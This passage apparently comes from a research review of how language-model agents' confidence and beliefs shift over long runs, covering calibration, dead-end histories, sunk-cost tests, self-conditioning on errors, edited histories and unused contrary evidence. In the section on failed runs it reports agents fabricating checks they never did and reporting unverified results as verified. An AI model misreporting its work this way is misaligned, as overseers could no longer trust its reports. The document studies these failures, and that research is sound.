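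The two results are compatible if models become entrenched while they reason alone and overreact when new data arrive. A long run alternates between these two situations. In Kumaran's quiz, models similarly favoured an answer they could see they had given, but gave too much weight to advice against it. Whether confidence rises or falls over a run would then depend partly on how much the agent reasons between observations and how often those observations contradict it. Nobody has tested this in agent runs. One important difference is that each result in the chemistry experiments was a number from a table, which leaves less room for interpretation than an ambiguous error message.

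Sobotka and colleagues studied games that come closer to a long run. They measured consistency by comparing each change in a model's belief with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and found that consistency declined as the games went on. In early rounds, the decoded beliefs followed the rule much better than the stated ones. The updates also became smaller over the games, which is expected as a belief settles, but the decline in consistency is not.

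More capable models may do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) tested models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem. These models had only been pretrained, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant or agent. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models came fairly close to the theorem in simulated trials, but all the models still departed from it when told to follow it. The newest models in the martingale tests date from early 2026, so the results may not apply to stronger models released since.

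### Two small studies with strong titles

Two papers have the phrase "calibration drift" in their titles, but neither provides much evidence of it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* introduces 150 questions but uses only 15 per model in its conversations. Only five of those are open-ended, so the fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on open-ended questions is based on five questions. Nothing changed on factual questions, but confidence was already close to 100% on those.

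The paper's calibration figures have a more serious problem. Its control condition repeated each question five times in separate conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error fell from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second. The paper describes this as natural improvement that is prevented when a model builds on its earlier answers. But a model has no memory of a separate conversation, so the second attempt can't benefit from the first. It is more likely that the attempts were scored differently. The paper also states that the model was asked for its confidence once per question, at a random turn, although the paper's main measure needs a reading at both the first turn and the last.

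Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model can lock on to its first hypothesis and become more certain as it reasons. Their mathematical argument assumes most of this. In their model, the first hypothesis settles whether the answer is right, and confidence depends on how much of the later text agrees with it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with prompts asking for four amounts of reasoning:

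| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points |

Overconfidence halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, although the paper's title suggests the opposite. Accuracy rose by 28 points, while average confidence rose only from 95.4% to 98.4%. The increase in accuracy also contradicts the assumption that the first hypothesis determines the final answer.

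Only 42% of responses contained a usable answer and confidence figure, and these may have been more confident than the rest. The reported calibration errors, between 0.015 and 0.104, can't be right, because expected calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245. The experiment also compared separate attempts with different prompts, so it doesn't show how confidence changes within one attempt.

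### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether drift is general, researchers would need to apply both designs to the same runs. They could run several current models on about 300 coding tasks with hidden tests and a similar number of search questions on a saved copy of the web. Before each run and after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, they would save the agent's complete state and ask in a side conversation, "What is the probability that this run will succeed?" They would keep the question and answer out of the agent's own history. Asking twice in separate copies would show how much the answers vary by chance.

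A separate copy of the model would answer the same question after reading the same history, presented as another agent's work. A third judge would see only the current state of the files. If the acting agent's confidence rose and the copy's did not, the likely cause would be that the agent saw the history as its own work. If both became more confident, the content of the history would be a better explanation.

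The researchers would also need to know how far confidence should have moved. Most directly, they could restart the agent ten times from each saved state and count how often it succeeds. With 300 tasks and four checkpoints, this would take 12,000 partial runs per model. Ten restarts give only a rough estimate of the success rate from one state, but the average over 300 tasks would be accurate to about 3 percentage points.

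Researchers could use less compute by training a separate predictor on other agents' partial runs. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a predictor of this kind on 4,989 public runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified. Its errors were mostly similar across new agents, but it was about 14 points overconfident when predicting success for GPT-5-mini and 11 points overconfident when predicting failure for Claude Opus 4.6. An error that large could be mistaken for drift, so researchers would have to check the predictor against restarts for each model.

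A further test could check whether agents count the same evidence twice. In some copies of a run, researchers would repeat a test result that the agent had already seen, labeled as a duplicate. In others, they would add unrelated text of the same length. The duplicate contains no new evidence, so if it changed the agent's confidence more than the unrelated text did, the extra change would be an error.

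If drift is general, the acting agent's confidence will move away from the restart success rate in the same direction for most models and on both kinds of task. If the studies disagree because of their designs, measured confidence in the same runs will rise when the acting agent reports it and researchers average by step number, and fall when a separate reader reports it and researchers average by the fraction of the run completed.

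## Whether length or the content of the history does the damage

When the agent in the date example begins its third fix, its history is much longer than at the start, and nearly all of it concerns the formatter and the cache. Either the length or the content could keep the agent from checking the storage code. Models tend to use information less well when it is deep in a long text, so the agent might not realize what it means that the date was still wrong after the rewrite. Or it might read the history well but keep returning to the formatter because most of the text is about it. A shorter history would help with the first problem, but not with the second if it still contained the mistaken diagnosis.

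To separate the effects of length and content, researchers have to compare histories of the same length with different content. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) did this in 1,000 small invented worlds. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, typically of 17 or 18 words, about fictional people and organisations, so a model can't answer from memory. An agent can open a document or run a search, which returns up to three results. Because a program wrote the documents, the researchers know which ones lead to the right answer. They tested ten models while varying the work already in the history, the order of the search results and, in a third experiment, a wrong hypothesis from the user.

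### Ten steps down a dead end

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents connect the event to its curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories, the correct answer. A separate chain connects the organising committee to Meridian Analytics, which is an incorrect answer.

Xiao and Yu started some runs with ten searches along the second chain already in the agent's history, as if the agent had made them. Other runs started with ten searches about unrelated people and organisations, whose total length was within 5% of the first set's. A third group started with no history. Every agent then had 12 tool calls. The researchers counted a switch if at least one search among those calls returned mostly documents from the route to the answer.

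| Model | No history | Ten neutral steps | Ten dead-end steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

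The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, has a safety filter that blocks invented tool histories, so it could not take part. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switching rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, the total loss of switching splits exactly into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The total loss can be split into the effect of having any history of that length and the effect of the dead-end content. For Qwen3-Next, length accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point loss and content for the other 63.5. For the seven models with smaller losses (3.6 to 17.4 points), all of the loss came from content. Qwen3-Next's rate had also dropped steeply after only two dead-end steps, when the history was still very short.

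Besides having failed, the dead-end history leads to a plausible answer, Meridian Analytics, while the neutral history mentions no candidate. Some agents may therefore have stopped looking because they thought they had found the answer. The prompt also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, which encouraged more searches about the committee after the ten already in the history.

In a further test, the agents started with an empty history and did the work themselves. The search tool favoured the dead end for the first five searches and then worked normally. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs but switched in 24 of those, so its main problem here was that its runs ended too soon. Claude Opus 5 reached a normal search in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them.

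Xiao and Yu also tested whether it mattered whose work the history described. They gave agents the same short list of dead-end steps, introduced either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. No model showed a detectable difference. The closest was Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points *less* after another assistant's notes. This counts against the idea that agents defend a plan because it is theirs, but the test varied only the label, and the agent had written none of the steps in either case. In Kumaran's quiz, the models had produced the answers themselves, and they favoured an answer when they could see they had given it.

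### Sunk costs without a trail to follow

Escalation of commitment, or the sunk-cost fallacy, is people's tendency to continue a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Xiao and Yu named their dead-end experiment after it. But when researchers give language models the classic sunk-cost tests, most of the effect disappears.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, whereas past spending raises people's willingness to continue by about 35 points. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) collected 2,000 responses from a model called Jev, which refused to invest every time. Past spending added 5 to 9 points to the probability that Jev assigned to investing, but never changed its choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that most models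 didn't match people's persistence in a task about when to abandon a goal.

The most detailed study, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), ran 6,500 trials on one model, o4-mini. In the first of four experiments, the model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done and then divided another $20 million between the two. It gave a failing division $4.65 million on average when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. By contrast, people in the original version of this experiment gave the most to failing divisions they had chosen themselves. As an adviser, o4-mini never supported putting more money into a division that had failed.

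Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other settings. When two copies of the model discussed the decision, they escalated in 46.2% of trials if one copy had the final say and in 99.2% if they decided as equals. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The two groups were almost the same size and put an average of 46.2% and 99.2% of the money into one of the divisions, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the paper gives 48.7%. The group averages are also identical to the escalation rates, which suggests a mistake in how the researchers coded the results.

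In the last experiment, the prompt described a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college fees to pay. Playing this executive, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. There was no comparison group without these pressures. The stock options gave the executive a financial reason to support the division, so the choice may have been self-interested rather than irrational. Because the whole story fitted in one prompt, the result is about the story's content, not a long history.

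The effect in Xiao and Yu's experiment probably comes from the leads in the history rather than a reluctance to waste past effort. A record of ten searches about the organising committee gives a model names to look up and a possible answer, while being told that money has gone into a project gives it no leads to follow.

### Which result comes first

An agent's early observations can affect its answer even when the amount of text stays the same. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, one question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right answer, Ines Ashdown, and two support Maren Morrow. The agent had three tool calls in total, and its first search returned one document supporting each name and one unrelated document. The researchers changed only which name came first.

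Agents chose the wrong name more often when it came first, by between 7.6 points for GLM-5 and 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models, and the tenth, Fable 5, left too many responses empty to tell. When the researchers instead put all five documents into the prompt at once, order made no detectable difference in nine models and a 7.5-point difference in Qwen3-Next.

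Agents that search have less evidence than agents given all five documents in the prompt, which may explain why they seem more prone to first impressions. The five documents favour the right answer by three to two, while an agent that searches once and opens both relevant results has one document for each name. The order may then break the tie. Many agents declined to choose, including GLM-5 in 89% of its trials.

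The tie can't explain every case, because some agents never opened the second document. When the wrong name came first, Claude Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right name in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those 58, but it did in 43% of the rest. The first result changed what Opus 5 read. MiniMax usually opened a document supporting the right name but still gave the wrong one in 66% of those trials, so the first result seems to have changed how it weighed what it read.

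### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if nothing about the agent changes. If each step is right with probability p, the chance of getting through t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. With 99% accuracy per step, that chance drops below half at step 69 and is 37% after 100 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy per step also falls as a task goes on. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so each mistake counted only once.

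To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, any loss of accuracy between the first turn and the hundredth must come from length. Smaller models did lose accuracy in this condition, but Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with over 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, all of these models became less accurate at turn 100, and larger size did not reduce the effect. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation resembles the theory of delusion, in that a model trained to continue text will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

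Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards steers these models toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models handle each turn independently. For models that don't reason, keeping only the most recent turns in the history reduced the problem. That works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest number, but a coding agent may need an error message from 80 steps ago.

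Later experiments show that reasoning models are not generally immune. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. These are average scores over four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Change |
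|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | −13.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | −15.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | −33.2 points |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that was unaffected in the adding task. A sum is easy to redo from scratch, but a wrong solution to a hard problem gives the model an approach it might not otherwise have taken. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this in the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The models' solutions were closer in structure to the wrong ones when the models had seen those first. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

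The extra text is unlikely to be the cause, because adding correct solutions generally improved scores. The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell only a little, so the problem may have largely disappeared in mathematics for the most capable models. It remains in search, where Claude Opus 5, which is newer than both, still switched 15 points less often after a dead-end history.

It is harder to say how often self-conditioning causes failures in real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs and judged that about 20% resembled self-conditioning on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough. In one of their examples, an agent keeps rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results, which it could also do because it has no better idea.

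An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B processed a list of records and numbered each one. Partway through, Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier numbers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

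Irrelevant text did even more damage to the count. Without it, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of unrelated text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. This was probably because the text separated the model's next answer from the number it had to continue, rather than because it lengthened the prompt. The blocks did not stay in the history, and they made the typical prompt at step 100 only about 14% longer. The runs without them soon passed that length and still counted correctly to step 400. The model did not reason before answering, so a current agent might do better.

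### Beliefs that follow the context

In the examples so far, the history has mostly kept models committed to a mistake, but it can also change a view they started with. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, gave them a task that filled their context with text, and then asked again. For ten rounds, some models either debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model or read its arguments. Others read long political texts or did web research, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often their stated position changed.

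| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. These choices changed too, sometimes less than the stated opinions and sometimes more. After research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases but its choice of tool in 9.9%.

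More text did not always change the models more. Under persuasion, their stated opinions moved in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. When Geng and colleagues increased the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, the effect of conservative texts grew. Progressive texts had their effect early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move that way.

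They then tried to identify the sentences responsible. On a selected set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases. After they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question, it still did so in 83% to 90% of cases. They conclude that the general slant of a text matters more than particular facts in it. But a book can argue a position in many ways, and their software may have missed relevant passages that were worded differently.

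The comparison is with the model's own first answer, not with its answer after reading unrelated text of the same length. Some answers would have changed by chance, which matters most for the small figures in the research column. But chance would not explain why reading moved the models towards the politics of the text. These questions have no agreed answers, so a change of position isn't necessarily an error. Still, the result counts against the idea that a growing history makes a model rigid. A model may look stubborn or fickle depending on whether the history argues for or against its current view.

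### Correcting the history without correcting the world

Removing mistakes from the history undoes their harm in the adding task, because the running total exists only in the text. But if an agent has written a wrong value to a database, editing the history does not correct the database.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. They froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had entered a wrong value. They edited the history but left the grid unchanged, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over for up to 24 steps. They measured recovery, the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots that held the right value at the end.

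| Change to the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| A note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| A note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| The agent's mistaken step rewritten as if it had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note and the false record both contain the right value, but the note raised recovery by 15 points over the empty note, while the false record lowered it by 6 points compared with no edit. A model that reads a false record has no reason to go back to that slot. This explains only part of the loss, because about two-thirds of it fell on other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no firm explanation for that. Most of the truthful note's benefit came from the slot it identified, so it mainly helped the agent fix that one mistake.

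The two edits differ in source as well as truth. The note came as a message from the user, while the false record appeared as the agent's own action, and models may pay more attention to users. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the world as well as the history. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the researchers froze runs just after the agent had changed data. They then set the message the agent had received to report success or failure, and separately kept or undid the change.

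| Whole-task success | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| The change is in place | 48.8% | 38.5% |

The same success message helped when it was true and hurt when it was false. After a false failure message, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated work that had already succeeded. When that work was adding a row to a database, the model added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. Six of eight models clearly showed this pattern. Some of the difference may come from how explicit the messages were, since the failure message also stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a short confirmation.

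False records of this kind occur without any editing. In the 1,350 AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the frozen states, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of those the grid still held a wrong value that a message had confirmed as set.

This matters for the many harnesses that replace a long history with a summary as the history nears the model's context limit. In the date example, "Fixed the date formatter" would be a bad summary because it presents a guess as a completed repair. A better one would be "Rewrote the date formatter and its tests pass, but the shop still shows the wrong day. Storage code not checked." This leaves out the details of the failed attempts but keeps the evidence against the diagnosis and mentions an alternative. Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits, not a working summariser, so their results don't show how often real summaries introduce such errors.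 A developer could use their method to measure this by freezing runs and comparing how agents perform with the summary and with the full history.

### How much is left for length

Length alone explains little of the persistence in these experiments. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, which offers the clearest comparison, ten neutral steps made only one of nine models less likely to change direction. But those steps were short searches, very different from the history of a run that has lasted for hours. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a small effect, since eight of the nine models switched every time with a neutral history.

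Some evidence suggests that length matters more in longer runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task appeared within a longer history, although the information they needed was still there. The longer history may also have contained more distracting material, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

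A more specific problem is how far back in the history something appeared. Serval's model also had to recognise records it had seen before. In the second half of each run, it missed 4% of repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, about the same as in the first half, but 25% of repeats from 150 steps earlier. An agent with this weakness might repeat a failed search because it doesn't recognise that it has already tried it, and an observer could mistake the repetition for attachment to a plan.

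Length also does harm indirectly, by giving mistakes more chances to enter the history. If each step has a 1% chance of adding a mistake, 63% of 100-step histories will contain at least one. In ordinary runs, the longest histories usually have the most errors and dead ends. Barkan and Kaddour plotted confidence over a run, but their curves can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. To separate them, researchers would have to give agents neutral histories of several hundred steps and check whether those agents still change direction as readily as agents that start fresh.

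## What agents do with evidence against their plan

After the agent in the date example rewrites the formatter, the shop still shows the wrong day. This is contrary evidence, an observation that makes the agent's diagnosis less likely to be right. Such evidence changes a plan only if the agent runs a search or test that could count against the plan, reads the result, recognises what it means and acts on it. An agent that fails at any of these steps continues with its plan, so someone who sees only its actions can't tell whether it dismissed the evidence or never saw it.

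### Looking for what might be wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear yes, but those numbers also fit many other rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because a yes shows that the guess is wrong.

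In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar game with a range of rules and up to 45 turns. They tested eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice each, with and without reasoning. All eleven mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess at the rule. For every ten such proposals, each model made between about one and seven that did not fit its guess. Models that tested against their guess more often tended to find the rule more often.

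That link doesn't show that looking for contrary evidence caused the success. When the researchers turned on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though the number of tests meant to contradict its guess fell from five to between one and two for every ten meant to confirm it. A test that fits a guess can also refute it if the true rule is narrower. Someone who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" will learn that the guess is wrong by trying 1, 2, 3. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, which make such tests less informative. A coding agent with a vague diagnosis might do well to start by testing cases that fit it.

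### A wrong suggestion from the user

Xiao and Yu tracked what happened to the evidence in later steps, using small invented worlds like those in their dead-end experiment. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents from the time credit Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later ones credit Maren Corvane. Some agents received only the question. Others also read that the user believed the answer was Maren Corvane but wasn't sure and wanted the agent to check. Every agent had eight tool calls.

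In the table, contrary evidence means documents that support the right name. Each arrow goes from the result without a suggestion to the result with a wrong suggestion.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Retrieved contrary evidence | Opened it | Gave the wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 points | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 points | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
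| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 points | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 points | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 points | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 points | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 points | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 points | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
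| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 points | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

An agent has to retrieve contrary evidence in a search before it can open it, and the suggestion could reduce either step. GPT-5.6 Luna opened contrary evidence in every run that retrieved any, so its drop came entirely from the searches. For Qwen3-Next, retrieval fell a little, but the larger drop was in opening what it had retrieved. It opened contrary evidence in 77% of the runs that retrieved any without the suggestion, and in 39% with it.

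When the user suggested Maren Corvane, 79% of Luna's searches contained that name, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. The search tool ranks documents by matching words, so these searches mostly returned pages that supported the suggestion. Luna may not have been trying to confirm it, since searching for a name is a natural way to check it. But Luna often didn't go on to try other searches, and a search for the book itself could have brought up both names.

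When a name had been suggested, MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the contrary evidence, but it still gave the wrong name in 45% of the runs where it did. Without a suggestion, it made the same mistake in 23% of such runs, so the suggestion accounts for only part of its errors. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely made this mistake without the suggestion. Each search result showed the first few words of the document, so agents could sometimes learn which name a document supported without opening it.

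The three larger Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so a wrong starting idea doesn't have to distort a search. But the idea came from the user, so the models that did worse may have been deferring to them instead of defending a hypothesis. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller, and the only clear one was a 9.5-point improvement for GLM-5. This is weak evidence that agents handle their own ideas well, because the people and books were invented, which gave a model no grounds for its first guess and little reason to keep it.

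### Evidence left unused in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, the agents were trying to answer research questions. An annotator read each run from start to finish, identified the earliest error that led to the failure, and looked for anything recorded before the run failed that contradicted the error.

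In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error came early, 18% of the way through the run. Many of the errors were bad decisions made with adequate information, and about a quarter were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a check it had never done. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already in the record when the agent made the error.

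In 41 of the 68 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. For example, one agent that was supposed to verify a list of nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In total, agents failed to act on the evidence in 60 runs (88%) and acted on it in only seven.

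In 34 of the 95 runs, agents responded to signs of trouble by trying again, making a new plan or doing something else, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents got stuck again in a different way. In the date example, the agent's new plan was to clear the cache, but it still believed that its rewrite had fixed the fault.

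Wang and colleagues also describe a run outside their sample in which the agent didn't even replan. In a simulated software company, it had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to Alex Turner, sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, although two observations had shown what was wrong.

The 88% figure comes from a sample of only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence overall. Suppose agents meet contrary evidence in 100 runs and act on it in 70. Four of those 70 runs fail, as do 29 of the other 30. Someone who read only the 33 failed runs would find that agents had not acted on the evidence in 29 of them, or 88%, although they acted on it in 70% of all runs.

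The finding that no response removed the error has a similar weakness. The annotator recorded the error that led to the failure, and an error that the agent had fully repaired would not usually lead to one. In 11 runs, people labelling the decisive mistake for a previous study had chosen an earlier step than the annotator did. In most of these runs, the agent had corrected that earlier mistake and then failed because of another.

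The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and nobody has checked its judgements about unused evidence against a person's. In 59% of the runs with both labels, the step it chose as the original error was within one step of the human label, but the two labels are defined differently, so they needn't agree. All the runs had failed, and a contradiction is easier to see once the outcome is known. The result shows that many failures contained a warning the agent could have used, but not how often agents miss such warnings in general.

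*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between seeing information and using it, in an experiment that included both successful and failed runs. The researchers put complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, agents saw that a solution file existed in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5% of runs that a command would return the complete solution, but used that command in only 0.5%.

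When gpt-oss-120b had found the solution file on Terminal-Bench, it used it 18% of the time with little reasoning and 46% of the time with a lot. But the file offered help rather than evidence against the agent's plan, and using it would have looked like cheating, so an agent that left it alone may have understood what it was. The experiment therefore supports the idea that agents overlook unexpected information, but it doesn't show whether they overlooked the file or chose not to use it.

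### Corrections in runs that succeeded

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied the opposite selection of runs. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. The human data came from people who thought aloud as they played. The model data came from published runs in which the harness either stored what the model had seen or had the model write the rules as code. GPT-5.6 Sol helped identify mistaken conclusions and later corrections in both sets of data.

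| | Model runs | Human runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs analysed | 119 | 144 |
| Wrong conclusions about the rules, later corrected | 451 of 593 (76%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Failed plans, later recovered from | 728 of 822 (89%) | 916 of 1,002 (91%) |

In one of the human cases, a player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. The player later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough and took back the earlier explanation.

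The models' 451 corrections are good evidence that agents can replace a false belief during a run. But the similar percentages don't show that models correct themselves as well as people do. The researchers found about five wrong conclusions in each model run and only one for every ten human runs. Models wrote their conclusions down in notes and code, where an annotator could check them. People say only part of what they think, so many of their mistakes probably went unrecorded, and the ones they mentioned may not be typical. With only 15 human cases, the true human correction rate could be from about 48% to 89%.

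The model runs came from different models with different amounts of computation, and the developers published different amounts of the reasoning. Both groups contain only successes, and a player who wins must have corrected any mistake that stood in the way. The 76% is therefore probably higher than the rate across all runs. Similarly, Wang's figures for failed runs probably make agents look worse than they are. The games also show the effect of each move immediately, whereas a research agent may wait many steps for a clear result.

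In both groups, players recovered from failed plans more often than they corrected false beliefs. This fits Wang's description of agents that change their next action but keep the belief behind it. A simpler explanation is that a player must get past a failed plan to win but can finish a game with a false belief that never matters.

Some models also gave up correct conclusions. When GPT-6 Astra carried only notes from one step to the next, it later departed from 55 of the 221 rules it had worked out. With a harness that kept more of its reasoning, it departed from 4 of 132. The second harness left less of a public record, so the comparison is rough. Still, an agent that loses track of why it reached a conclusion could abandon that conclusion without any evidence against it.

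### When replanning helps

Writing new plans improved agents' results in a test on live websites. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. The agent first listed subgoals and carried them out one at a time, while a language model separately checked whether each had been met. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent decided whether its plan could be saved, then either continued from the last success or wrote a new plan.

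One round of replanning substantially raised the success rate of GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study. The new plans were less similar to plans based on experts' annotations. For plans in ordinary language, the share of expert steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. But the agents completed more of the new subgoals, probably because the model had by then seen what the website could do. Moving further from an expert's plan can therefore be the better response to evidence.

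Aghzal and colleagues didn't compare the new plans with another try at the old ones, so part of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. Between replans, the agents were poor at using feedback. About 34% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10.4% of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times.

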